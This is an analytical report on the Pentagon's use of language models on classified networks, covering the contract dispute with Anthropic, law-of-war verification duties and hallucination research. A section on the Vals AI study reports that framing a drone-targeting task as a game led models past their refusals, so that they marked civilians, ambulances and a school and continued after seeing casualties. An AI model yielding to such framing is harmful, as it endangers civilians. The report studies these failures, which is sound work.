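Hegseth's memorandum requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and it gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. Michael defended the principle on 19 February, eight days after the Reuters story, in remarks to reporters that were published in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’* (2026). He said that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them and agencies turn them into regulations, and that no company should add "a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". He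 called such a veto "not democratic". On 27 February, Lazarus (2026) reported the same warning, that no private company should dictate the military's options, in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*.

Michael said "We want guardrails," but he wanted them "tuned for military applications". His example was a hypersonic missile from China that leaves 90 seconds to shoot it down, too little time for a person to react. Some of the Pentagon's critics agree with him about that case, including at least one of the AI company employees who backed Anthropic in court.

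Michael's practical worry is that a model could refuse a request during a fight. In early January, after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used its model in the raid. Anthropic describes the question as routine, but Michael took it as a threat to the military's access. On a podcast on 6 March he recalled thinking "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight, according to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*. He wanted several suppliers, all on the same terms. Without common terms, the eight companies on the classified networks could each apply their own rules within one operation, and commanders could not plan around them.

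This is a strong argument about who should decide, because voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. The replies to it are more modest than the quarrel suggests. Pirate Wires reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS News that the law has not "caught up" with some of the dangers. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that it would be fair to complain about a supplier that tried to impose its own rules. But she hoped Anthropic was only asking what the military was trying to do and how to help it do that safely, since the technology "fails in unpredictable ways".

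Michael's account of the law also omits that the department, which uses the models, can relax some of the rules itself. Many of the rules he relies on are the department's own regulations, and the Barrier Removal Board, which answers to his office, can waive requirements of that kind. It can't waive a statute, and no waiver releases the United States from the law of war. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog also found that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

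None of this settles how accurate the answers are. The law bears on that only through what it requires of the person reading them.

### What the law of war requires of that person

The main written rule, in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It still accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. The Decoder notes that American targeting doctrine leaves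 the decision to strike with the commander, who must distinguish military objects from civilian ones.

In the example of the warehouse with the invented rockets, the duty to verify rests on people, who can't pass it to software. The model's sentence about rockets can at best lead them to an actual observation of the warehouse, so somebody has to open the report behind it. If no report mentions the contents and nothing else marks the building as military, the presumption of civilian status protects it. A commander may normally rely on what the staff report in good faith, so most of this work falls to the analyst and the people who vet the target. If they have two hours and the check takes a minute, they can't reasonably call it infeasible.

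Cases are harder when there is less time. The law sets no required percentage of certainty, and how much checking is feasible depends partly on the pace of operations, which AI speeds up. Suppose a staff nominates 500 targets in a day and the sources for each take ten minutes to check. That is about 83 hours of work, or roughly ten analysts on eight-hour shifts. A headquarters that assigns only two analysts has to skip most of the targets or strike them unchecked, and it may then argue that checking wasn't feasible. That argument is strong for a mobile missile launcher about to fire but weak for a warehouse, which won't move while the commander waits for the check. The treaty doesn't specify how far a military may use a pace it chose itself as an excuse.

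What counts as verification is also unsettled when the first source is a model. A second model reading the same reports might count as a check on the summary, but hardly as a check on the target itself. Lawyers judge a commander by the information available at the time, so an attack based on a false but credible report can be lawful if the staff took the precautions they could.

That standard makes the commander's knowledge of the tool important. A commander who knows that a model invents one detail in 20 has reason to open every source, while one who knows it invents one in 20,000 might reasonably concentrate on the few details that would decide the strike. Without a figure, a commander can't tell how much checking is enough. If the Pentagon treats tests as an obstacle, it gives commanders less of the information they need to comply with the law, so it can't also rely on the law to control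 the errors.

In *Written Statement for the Record*, prepared for the 14 May hearing, Stanley (2026) listed "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict" among the services that AI agents on GenAI.mil provide, in place of "static manuals". A static manual is slow to search, but it doesn't make up rules. An officer who asks an agent whether a presumption of civilian status applies is relying on a language model for the legal limit as well as the facts, and the model could get both wrong.

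### People make the decisions

Officials most often promise that a person will decide. On 11 March 2026, in the second week of the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in a video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). On 16 April he told a Pentagon briefing that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. President Trump told *Time* in early April that a human would always make lethal decisions.

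These statements describe practice and intention. They are broader than the Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons, which in its 2023 version required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not require a person to approve every shot. In Michael's example of the 90-second missile, "always" would probably not hold.

Officials combine the promise with a claim about what models add. Stanley wrote that analysts in earlier wars typically spent 16-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies, then transferred information by hand between eight disconnected screens. That probably produced many mistakes. By September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" such systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). A single shared system removes many chances for copying errors, but a false entry in it will reach more people.

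Stanley added that AI can sift large datasets "faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone". This is the closest any of these officials comes to claiming that AI reduces error. He gave no figures, and he was describing Project Maven's image-recognition software, which finds objects in video, so his claim can't be evidence about a language model's summary of forty reports. "The question now is not whether it works," he wrote later, based on the campaign in Iran, but the results he cited were numbers of targets and hours saved.

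The promise of human decisions is also in tension with the promise of greater volume. On 19 February Michael described taking an analyst who can review 1,000 satellite images and letting that person "review 1 million". At one minute per image, 1,000 images take about 17 hours, and a million would take more than eight years of full-time work. So software will review the million images, and the analyst will look only at the ones it selects. That may well be a large improvement, since nobody was looking at the other 999,000 before. But a final decision about a target will then come after a great many smaller decisions that no person made.

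Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September told lawmakers that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Two days later, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story of a near miss in which the military made plans to act on a false intelligence report, prepared with AI, about a Chinese ship.

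### What officials have said about false answers

Pentagon officials have given few direct replies on hallucination, and nearly all of them concern the unclassified platform. The frankest came under an earlier administration. In March 2024 Craig Martell, who then held Stanley's current job, told Congress that the danger of generative AI was the "very high cognitive load" of validating its output, as quoted in Washington Technology's *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024).

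When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, the Department of War's announcement claimed that Gemini's use of retrieved documents and Google Search makes its output reliable and "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". Both measures are sensible, but the department published no error rate with or without them, and Google Search isn't available on a classified network. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that the tool reminds users to double-check everything it produces. That is good advice, but it implies that the other measures aren't enough.

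Michael gave his most direct answer in the 19 February conversation, when he told reporters that "we always encourage people" to check what AI has written, "just as you do in your consumer life". He said of the rollout, "so far, so good". He was describing a platform on which people wrote job descriptions and built spreadsheets, and encouragement may be about right for that work. It would be a very weak rule for targeting, because a mistake there could hurt other people, while consumers who skip the check mostly hurt themselves.

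On the March podcast, Michael discussed hallucination as a form of sabotage, worrying that a rogue developer might "poison the model" or deliberately train it to hallucinate. That is a legitimate fear about a supplier, but it has little to do with the researchers' warning about models that invent things unintentionally. His June call for companies to be "careful and thoughtful" concerned models that could serve as cyber weapons, according to Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. Stanley's written testimony in May doesn't mention hallucination.

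The department has also offered free training since the launch. According to Stanley's figures in May, more than 30,000 of over 1.2 million users had received it, or roughly one in 40. Live and on-demand courses now exist for each of the three models on GenAI.mil. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the department's account of the August launch of those two models, suggested that users could now get "a first, second and third opinion". This could expose some hallucinations if users ask all three models and the models don't share the same mistake. The Pentagon's responsible AI office had little capacity to do more, because it had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

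Officials have not publicly described comparable steps for the classified networks, such as requiring every factual sentence to link to its source or a second person to open the link. These may exist in secret, but if so, they take time. Cooper said AI does in seconds work that once took hours or days, but an analyst can't read the reports behind a summary in seconds. The whole process therefore takes much longer than Cooper's figure unless the analyst skips the check that Michael encourages.

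## The AI companies' position: limits on what models may be used for

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all want to sell to the military, and none objects to the use of language models on classified networks. They differ over which tasks to rule out and how to enforce the limits. Anthropic has argued most openly that the models are too unreliable for some of the work.

### Anthropic's argument from reliability

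Dario Amodei rejected the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" terms on 26 February, fifteen days after the Reuters story. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he kept exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He objects to the surveillance on civil liberties grounds, and to the weapons mainly because current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and because Anthropic won't knowingly supply a product that endangers American troops and civilians.

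He doesn't oppose such weapons in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical" to national defence, and that the partly autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine are vital. He also said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. So he seems to regard the limit as temporary, though he gave no error rate for today's models and didn't say what rate would lead Anthropic to lift it.

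Anthropic accepts far more uses than it excludes. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, and he also supported lawful foreign intelligence work. In the warehouse example, the invented rockets first appear in intelligence analysis and reach the pilot through operational planning. Anthropic's exception for autonomous weapons would not have stopped the error, because people made every decision. Amodei also wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's use of Claude. That is a good answer to the complaint that Anthropic was obstructing the Pentagon, but it also suggests that the exceptions had prevented very few uses.

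Shoker and Dorsey make a similar criticism of the whole industry. They call the companies' red lines "a remarkably low bar" because the lines deal with extreme cases, while the companies help build tools that select, prioritize and validate targets. Ruling out full autonomy does at least keep a person in the process who may catch a false statement.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work the day after Amodei's statement and published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI's three red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

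That condition makes the clause weaker than Anthropic's. No law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth, and the department's own directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* noted that a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to maintain "human responsibility for the use of force" closely matched that policy. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting a directive.

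OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model, which runs only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety software and cleared OpenAI engineers involved. It argues that the contract rules out fully autonomous weapons in practice, because they would need a model on board. This barrier is sensible for a drone that has lost its radio link but less convincing for a weapon with a working connection, and it does not prevent a chatbot from drafting a target list.

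Two of OpenAI's terms could affect how much harm false answers do. One repeats the directive's requirement of "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, under realistic conditions and before deployment. This is the closest the published wording comes to a rule about accuracy, but it may not cover a chatbot that summarizes forty reports, which is not obviously part of a weapon system. OpenAI announced the other term on 2 March, saying that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. That keeps the model out of some offices that write intelligence reports, though military commands have their own intelligence staff.

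Google confirmed on 28 April that it had a deal with the Pentagon for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web. The day before, more than 580 of its employees had signed a letter urging the company to refuse. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), a spokesperson said Google still held that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight".

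The reported contract wording is similar, and it explicitly includes "target selection" under autonomous weapons. But it denies Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Reuters said in its story in The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the wording. Legal experts cited by The Decoder thought the safety clauses had no force.

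xAI has said the least. A defence official confirmed that it had agreed to "all lawful use" of Grok on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). A few days earlier the company had not responded to several requests for comment for Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

That second story also described a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, which xAI entered. OpenAI limited its part to turning voice commands into digital instructions, and excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection. This limit is stricter than any in OpenAI's published contract, and it would keep the model away from the task that worries the researchers most.

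### The agreements of 1 May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI) and the start-up Reflection. It added Oracle a few hours later. The approval covers Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of the companies already had contracts, and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not announce when the models would arrive or what it was paying.

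Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the Pentagon left out Anthropic because of the dispute over restrictions. Emil Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He is right as far as outages and refusals go.

Little is known about the terms. In her letter of 6 July, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and whether OpenAI's wording from February was still in place in May. She also asked how the department validates the accuracy of AI-generated targeting information and compares the accuracy of different suppliers' models. She noted that Reflection had yet to release any model publicly, so outsiders could not have tested one. In September, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported on records that The Intercept had sued to obtain,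 covering the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Anthropic's dispute went to two courts because the department had labelled the company a supply chain risk under two legal provisions. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reports that the majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

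At the start of December 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic, the first of the four companies on those networks, was leaving.

### Whether the limits reduce false answers

In a made-up example, staff on a classified network ask a model 10,000 questions a month, 200 of them about targets, and the model invents something in 1% of its answers. That gives 100 answers with invented information, two of them about targets. A usage policy that ruled out targeting would only reduce the total to 98, but it would keep the two errors most likely to kill someone out of the target folders.

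So a usage policy can prevent deaths without making the model any more accurate. It also works when nobody knows the model's error rate, which is an advantage here. However, people would then have to answer the 200 questions without the model, and they make mistakes too.

None of the published terms rules out targeting altogether. A ban on fully autonomous weapons applies only when no person makes the decision. If Admiral Cooper is right that people always make the final decision, the ban would apply to no cases, and all 200 questions and the two inventions would remain.

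Safeguards don't check facts either. A filter might block the question about the warehouse's munitions because it concerns weapons, but that would prevent a true answer as well as the false one about rockets.

Pressure to reduce refusals could still make answers worse. Records obtained by The Intercept show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). If testers count every failure to answer as a refusal, developers have a reason to train models not to give replies such as "the reports don't record the contents", which is the correct reply in the warehouse example. The Pentagon may well count refusals more carefully than this.

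### When a refusal is the failure

Michael replies to the companies that a refusal in combat can itself get people killed, which is why he worried about a guardrail triggering in the next fight. The appeals court gave him some support. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, a post on a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) interpreted the ruling to mean that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

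He is clearly right about his example of a missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, where a refusal is about as bad as a wrong answer. But an analyst working on a target folder usually has hours or days, long enough to open the reports or try another model after a refusal, so a false answer there is probably more dangerous than a refusal.

### The Vals AI study

In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 17 November, Jaff and Ozerov of the model evaluation company Vals AI tested how firm the safeguards are by asking models to do part of the work of an autonomous weapon. They tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

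The researchers built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances, and saved images from almost 200 camera positions. They told the models to draw boxes around "military targets" or "military objectives". About half of the models identified targets immediately, and almost all did so when told it was for a game, according to Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*.

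*You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 selected at least one target 71% of the time without any trick. When the models were told they were playing a video game, the rate rose from 36% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 6% to 92% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. No filter outside the models blocked a request.

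In a second test, the models reported whether people were visible in images from an observer drone. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the model then received an image of the aftermath. Most models continued the task after seeing casualties. GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations, though it received aftermath images after 20 of its reports.

The third test used real satellite images of Minab, taken before the American strike there, in which a school stands next to a military complex. (Claude has reportedly helped with American targeting in that war.) EconoTimes gave the share of trials in which four of the models marked the school as a target, with 32 trials for each condition:

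| Model | Asked plainly | Told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

Telling Opus 5.5 that the task was a game changed its result by only one trial in 32. The OpenAI models did much better when asked plainly, but GPT-6 Astra was probably declining the task rather than recognizing the school, since it also marked almost nothing in the drone images until it was told about a game. Once it stopped refusing, it marked the school in more than a quarter of trials, so the safeguard had protected the school without the model being any better at telling a school from a barracks.

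Vals AI did not try to measure targeting accuracy, performance in real military workflows or compliance with the law of war, and it didn't ask the models to decide on strikes. The study also doesn't mainly measure invented facts. A model that marks a school may have misread the image, or recognized the school and marked it anyway, and neither is the same as inventing a military use for the building.

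The results also matter less for the Pentagon than for an armed group that can buy access to the models. The Pentagon does not need to disguise its requests as part of a game, because its contracts already allow lawful military use. Anthropic told TechCrunch that the tested examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards, according to EconoTimes, while OpenAI was working on changes to how its models handle drones.

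### The ARMOR 2025 benchmark

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the rules that American forces are supposed to follow. Its 519 multiple-choice questions, each with three options, are based on the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions, and people checked the answers against the source texts. One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer combines the rule against excessive civilian harm with the duty to take feasible precautions.

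The paper reports testing 21 models but lists scores for 20, ranging from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Guessing would score about 33%. A score of 95.4% means roughly 24 wrong answers out of 519. Scores were lowest on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the newest ones may do better.

Most models refused no questions, and the one that refused most often, Qwen 3 Next 80B, turned down nine, or 1.7%. Every model that refused any gave at least four times as many wrong answers as refusals, which suggests that error is the bigger problem, at least for questions about rules. But Johns and colleagues had reviewed the questions to keep violence out of them, so that particular words would not trigger filters. Refusals are probably more common when an officer asks about a real attack.

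They side with the Pentagon on refusals, arguing that a refusal "is not benign" because it leaves the operator without help. They also count any reply other than the three options as a refusal, so "I don't know" would count as one. That is harmless in a test where one option is always correct, but it would be a bad way to score a model that reads intelligence reports.

The paper also warns that some models "hallucinate rules or invent constraints when asked to justify actions". It gives no rate for this, and its scores can't be used to calculate one, because a model that only has to choose A, B or C has almost no room to make anything up.

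## How often current models invent facts

Researchers usually measure hallucination by having a model write its own answers, and the results depend heavily on the task. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave wrong answers to 45% of the encyclopedia questions it tried to answer from memory. The paper also cited a test in which the same model had a hallucination rate of 1.5% when summarizing news text it had been given.

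So a single hallucination rate for "AI" is of little use to a commander who doesn't know which task, model and date it applies to. Most of these tests also count ordinary mistakes as hallucinations, so their rates somewhat overstate how often models invent facts.

### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models invent facts. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season.

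A model can learn to spell a word from the many sentences that use it, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can learn one only from text that states the date. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many places in their training text. They do much worse with a person whose date of birth appears only once, in an obituary.

The paper's proof concerns pretraining, the stage in which developers fit a model to a huge body of text. It links the task of writing true statements to the easier task of recognizing them. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half false, and sort them by whether the model gives each one a probability above a certain threshold. Then

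*err* ≥ 2*m* − *v*/*e* − *δ*

Here *err* is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and *m* is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. The term *v*/*e* is the number of acceptable answers to a question divided by the number of wrong ones, which is only 1/364 for a birthday. The term *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Ordinary pretraining tends to produce similar calibration in a model, so *δ* is usually small. If a model has no information about a set of birthdays, it sorts about half of the pile wrongly, and the formula puts its error rate close to 100%.

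To estimate how many facts are this hard, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's: if many items in a sample appear exactly once, the sample probably missed many more. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. A model fresh from pretraining should then hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Much of what a targeting staff wants to know is like an obscure person's birthday. The contents of a particular warehouse follow no pattern a model could learn, and public text probably never mentions them.

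Models also make mistakes because they repeat errors from their training text or are bad at a particular task. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. More reasoning helps with that kind of mistake, but it can't supply a birthday that wasn't in the training text.

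None of this makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list of questions and answers, used a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replied "I don't know." Such a program would be nearly useless for intelligence work. A practical model has to answer new questions, and its developers have to decide how high its confidence must be before it answers.

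### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to stop it from making false statements. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining problem to how benchmarks are scored. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a probability *p* of being right averages *p* points by answering, so guessing is always the better strategy, even when *p* is 1 in 365. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Because developers compete on these scores, they have a reason to prefer models that guess instead of saying "I don't know".

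They propose to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, and to state the rule in the question. The expected score for answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should say that it doesn't know. At 95% it would expect half a point and should answer.

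A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows how much the rule matters. Two models can each answer 60 of the questions correctly. On the other 40, one model responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 4 right.

| Confidence needed (*t*) | Cost of a wrong answer | Careful model's score | Bluffing model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −44 |
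| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −260 |

Kalai and colleagues list the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. The bluffing model scores best under the ordinary marking scheme in the top row.

The arithmetic is sound, but the paper offers only an argument and a survey of benchmarks, which don't show how much of today's hallucination comes from marking schemes. To find that out, developers would have to train similar models under different marking schemes and compare them.

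Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty for an error would ideally reflect the real harm it does, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on how the model is used. A military that buys a model for one job can estimate the harm more easily. If officers think one false entry in a target folder does as much harm as 99 correct entries do good, they should set the confidence threshold *t* at 0.99.

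### The range of 27 to 85 percent

In August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry wrote that frontier models hallucinate on "roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual queries" and that, when asked about things that don't exist, they invent answers up to 94% of the time. These numbers come from HalluLens, but it tested 13 models from 2024, several of which were small even then.

The 27% figure is for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the test, and the 85% figure is for Qwen2.5 7B, which has roughly a sixtieth as many parameters. Only three of the 13 models were commercial: GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3. Bang and colleagues used a model to write 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages on both famous and obscure subjects. One question was who played flute on "Living in the Material World". The models had to answer without a search engine.

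The rate also leaves out every question that a model declined to answer. Counting those questions changes the picture a good deal:

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 9% | 8% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 32% | 12% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 19% | 24% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 53% | 43% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 13% | 73% | 85% |

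The 13 models answered between 8% and 75% of all questions incorrectly. The lowest figure was for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that declined to answer most questions and got few right. Kane and Chaudhry's choice of rate is still defensible, because an officer reading an answer wants to know how often such answers are wrong. But their sentence presents this rate per attempted answer as a rate per query.

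The 94% comes from Mistral 7B, another small model. Bang and colleagues combined parts of real names to name animals, plants, bacteria and medicines that don't exist, and asked the models to describe them. Mistral 7B treated about 95% of them as real, GPT-4o 66% and Llama 3.1 405B 11%. For made-up businesses, events and products, the figure was 19% for GPT-4o and 2% for Llama 3.1 405B. This test is closer to the warehouse example than the flute question is, because the correct reply is that the model has no information.

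Kane and Chaudhry cited the range to show that reliability varies enormously by task. It does, and it varies just as much between models in HalluLens. The range is a poor guide to the reliability of what the Pentagon is buying two years later.

### Recall from memory in 2026

Newer figures for the same kind of task come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declined questions count as zero. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with *t* set to 0.5, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

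Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version from October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first. The model, which came out on 9 November, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Anyone who wants a hallucination rate from these results can choose among three:

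- about 12% of all the questions,
- about 13% of the answers it attempted, ignoring partial answers,
- about 57% of the questions it did not get right.

Artificial Analysis calls the last of these the "hallucination rate". It measures how often a model answers anyway when it doesn't know, not the share of its answers that are false.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon did far better on that measure, with 4%, so it answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly. But its net score was lower than Fable 5.2's, which means it answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, came next with 8%, and on an earlier results page from Artificial Analysis, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%.

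The better choice between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon depends on how much harm a false answer would do. Raising the penalty for a false answer from 1 to 9 lowers Fable 5.2's score from 67 to 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. Gemini 4 Argon would beat that if it got more than about 5% of the questions right. If recall from memory were all that mattered, an office that drafts background papers might reasonably prefer Fable 5.2, and a targeting cell might prefer Gemini. Either model might decline to answer more often if its instructions stated the higher penalty.

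Models' recall of facts has improved quickly. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the most right answers on the original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, with 57% right and about 37% wrong. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 67% right and about 24% wrong. Models don't seem to have improved by memorizing the published questions, since the 86 models that Artificial Analysis compared in October scored almost the same on its private questions as on the published ones.

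A new release can be less careful than the last. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. If the Pentagon meets its aim of fielding new models within 30 days, a change like that would arrive before many users had learned how often the old version invented facts.

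### The companies' own figures

The companies publish test results in documents called system cards, but the cards use different questions and definitions, so their rates are hard to compare. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, reports that on factual questions in several languages, the model answered 12.1% wrongly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%. That leaves about 33% right, so roughly 27% of the answers it attempted were wrong. Fable 5.2 also answered about 12% wrongly on its own test, but it attempted far more questions.

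OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra are lower but harder to interpret. On 3 September 2026 the company announced a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that within hours the figures on the page had changed to 2% and 9.4%, and later changed back. A spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. That explanation is reasonable, but noise of that size is about as large as Astra's reported rate.

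OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists only one hallucination test in its contents, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". Flagged conversations are probably harder than average, so a rate based on them would overstate the errors in ordinary use. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

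Relative improvements don't show how often a model still invents facts. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A cut of about half could take the rate from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and a commander would want to treat those two models very differently.

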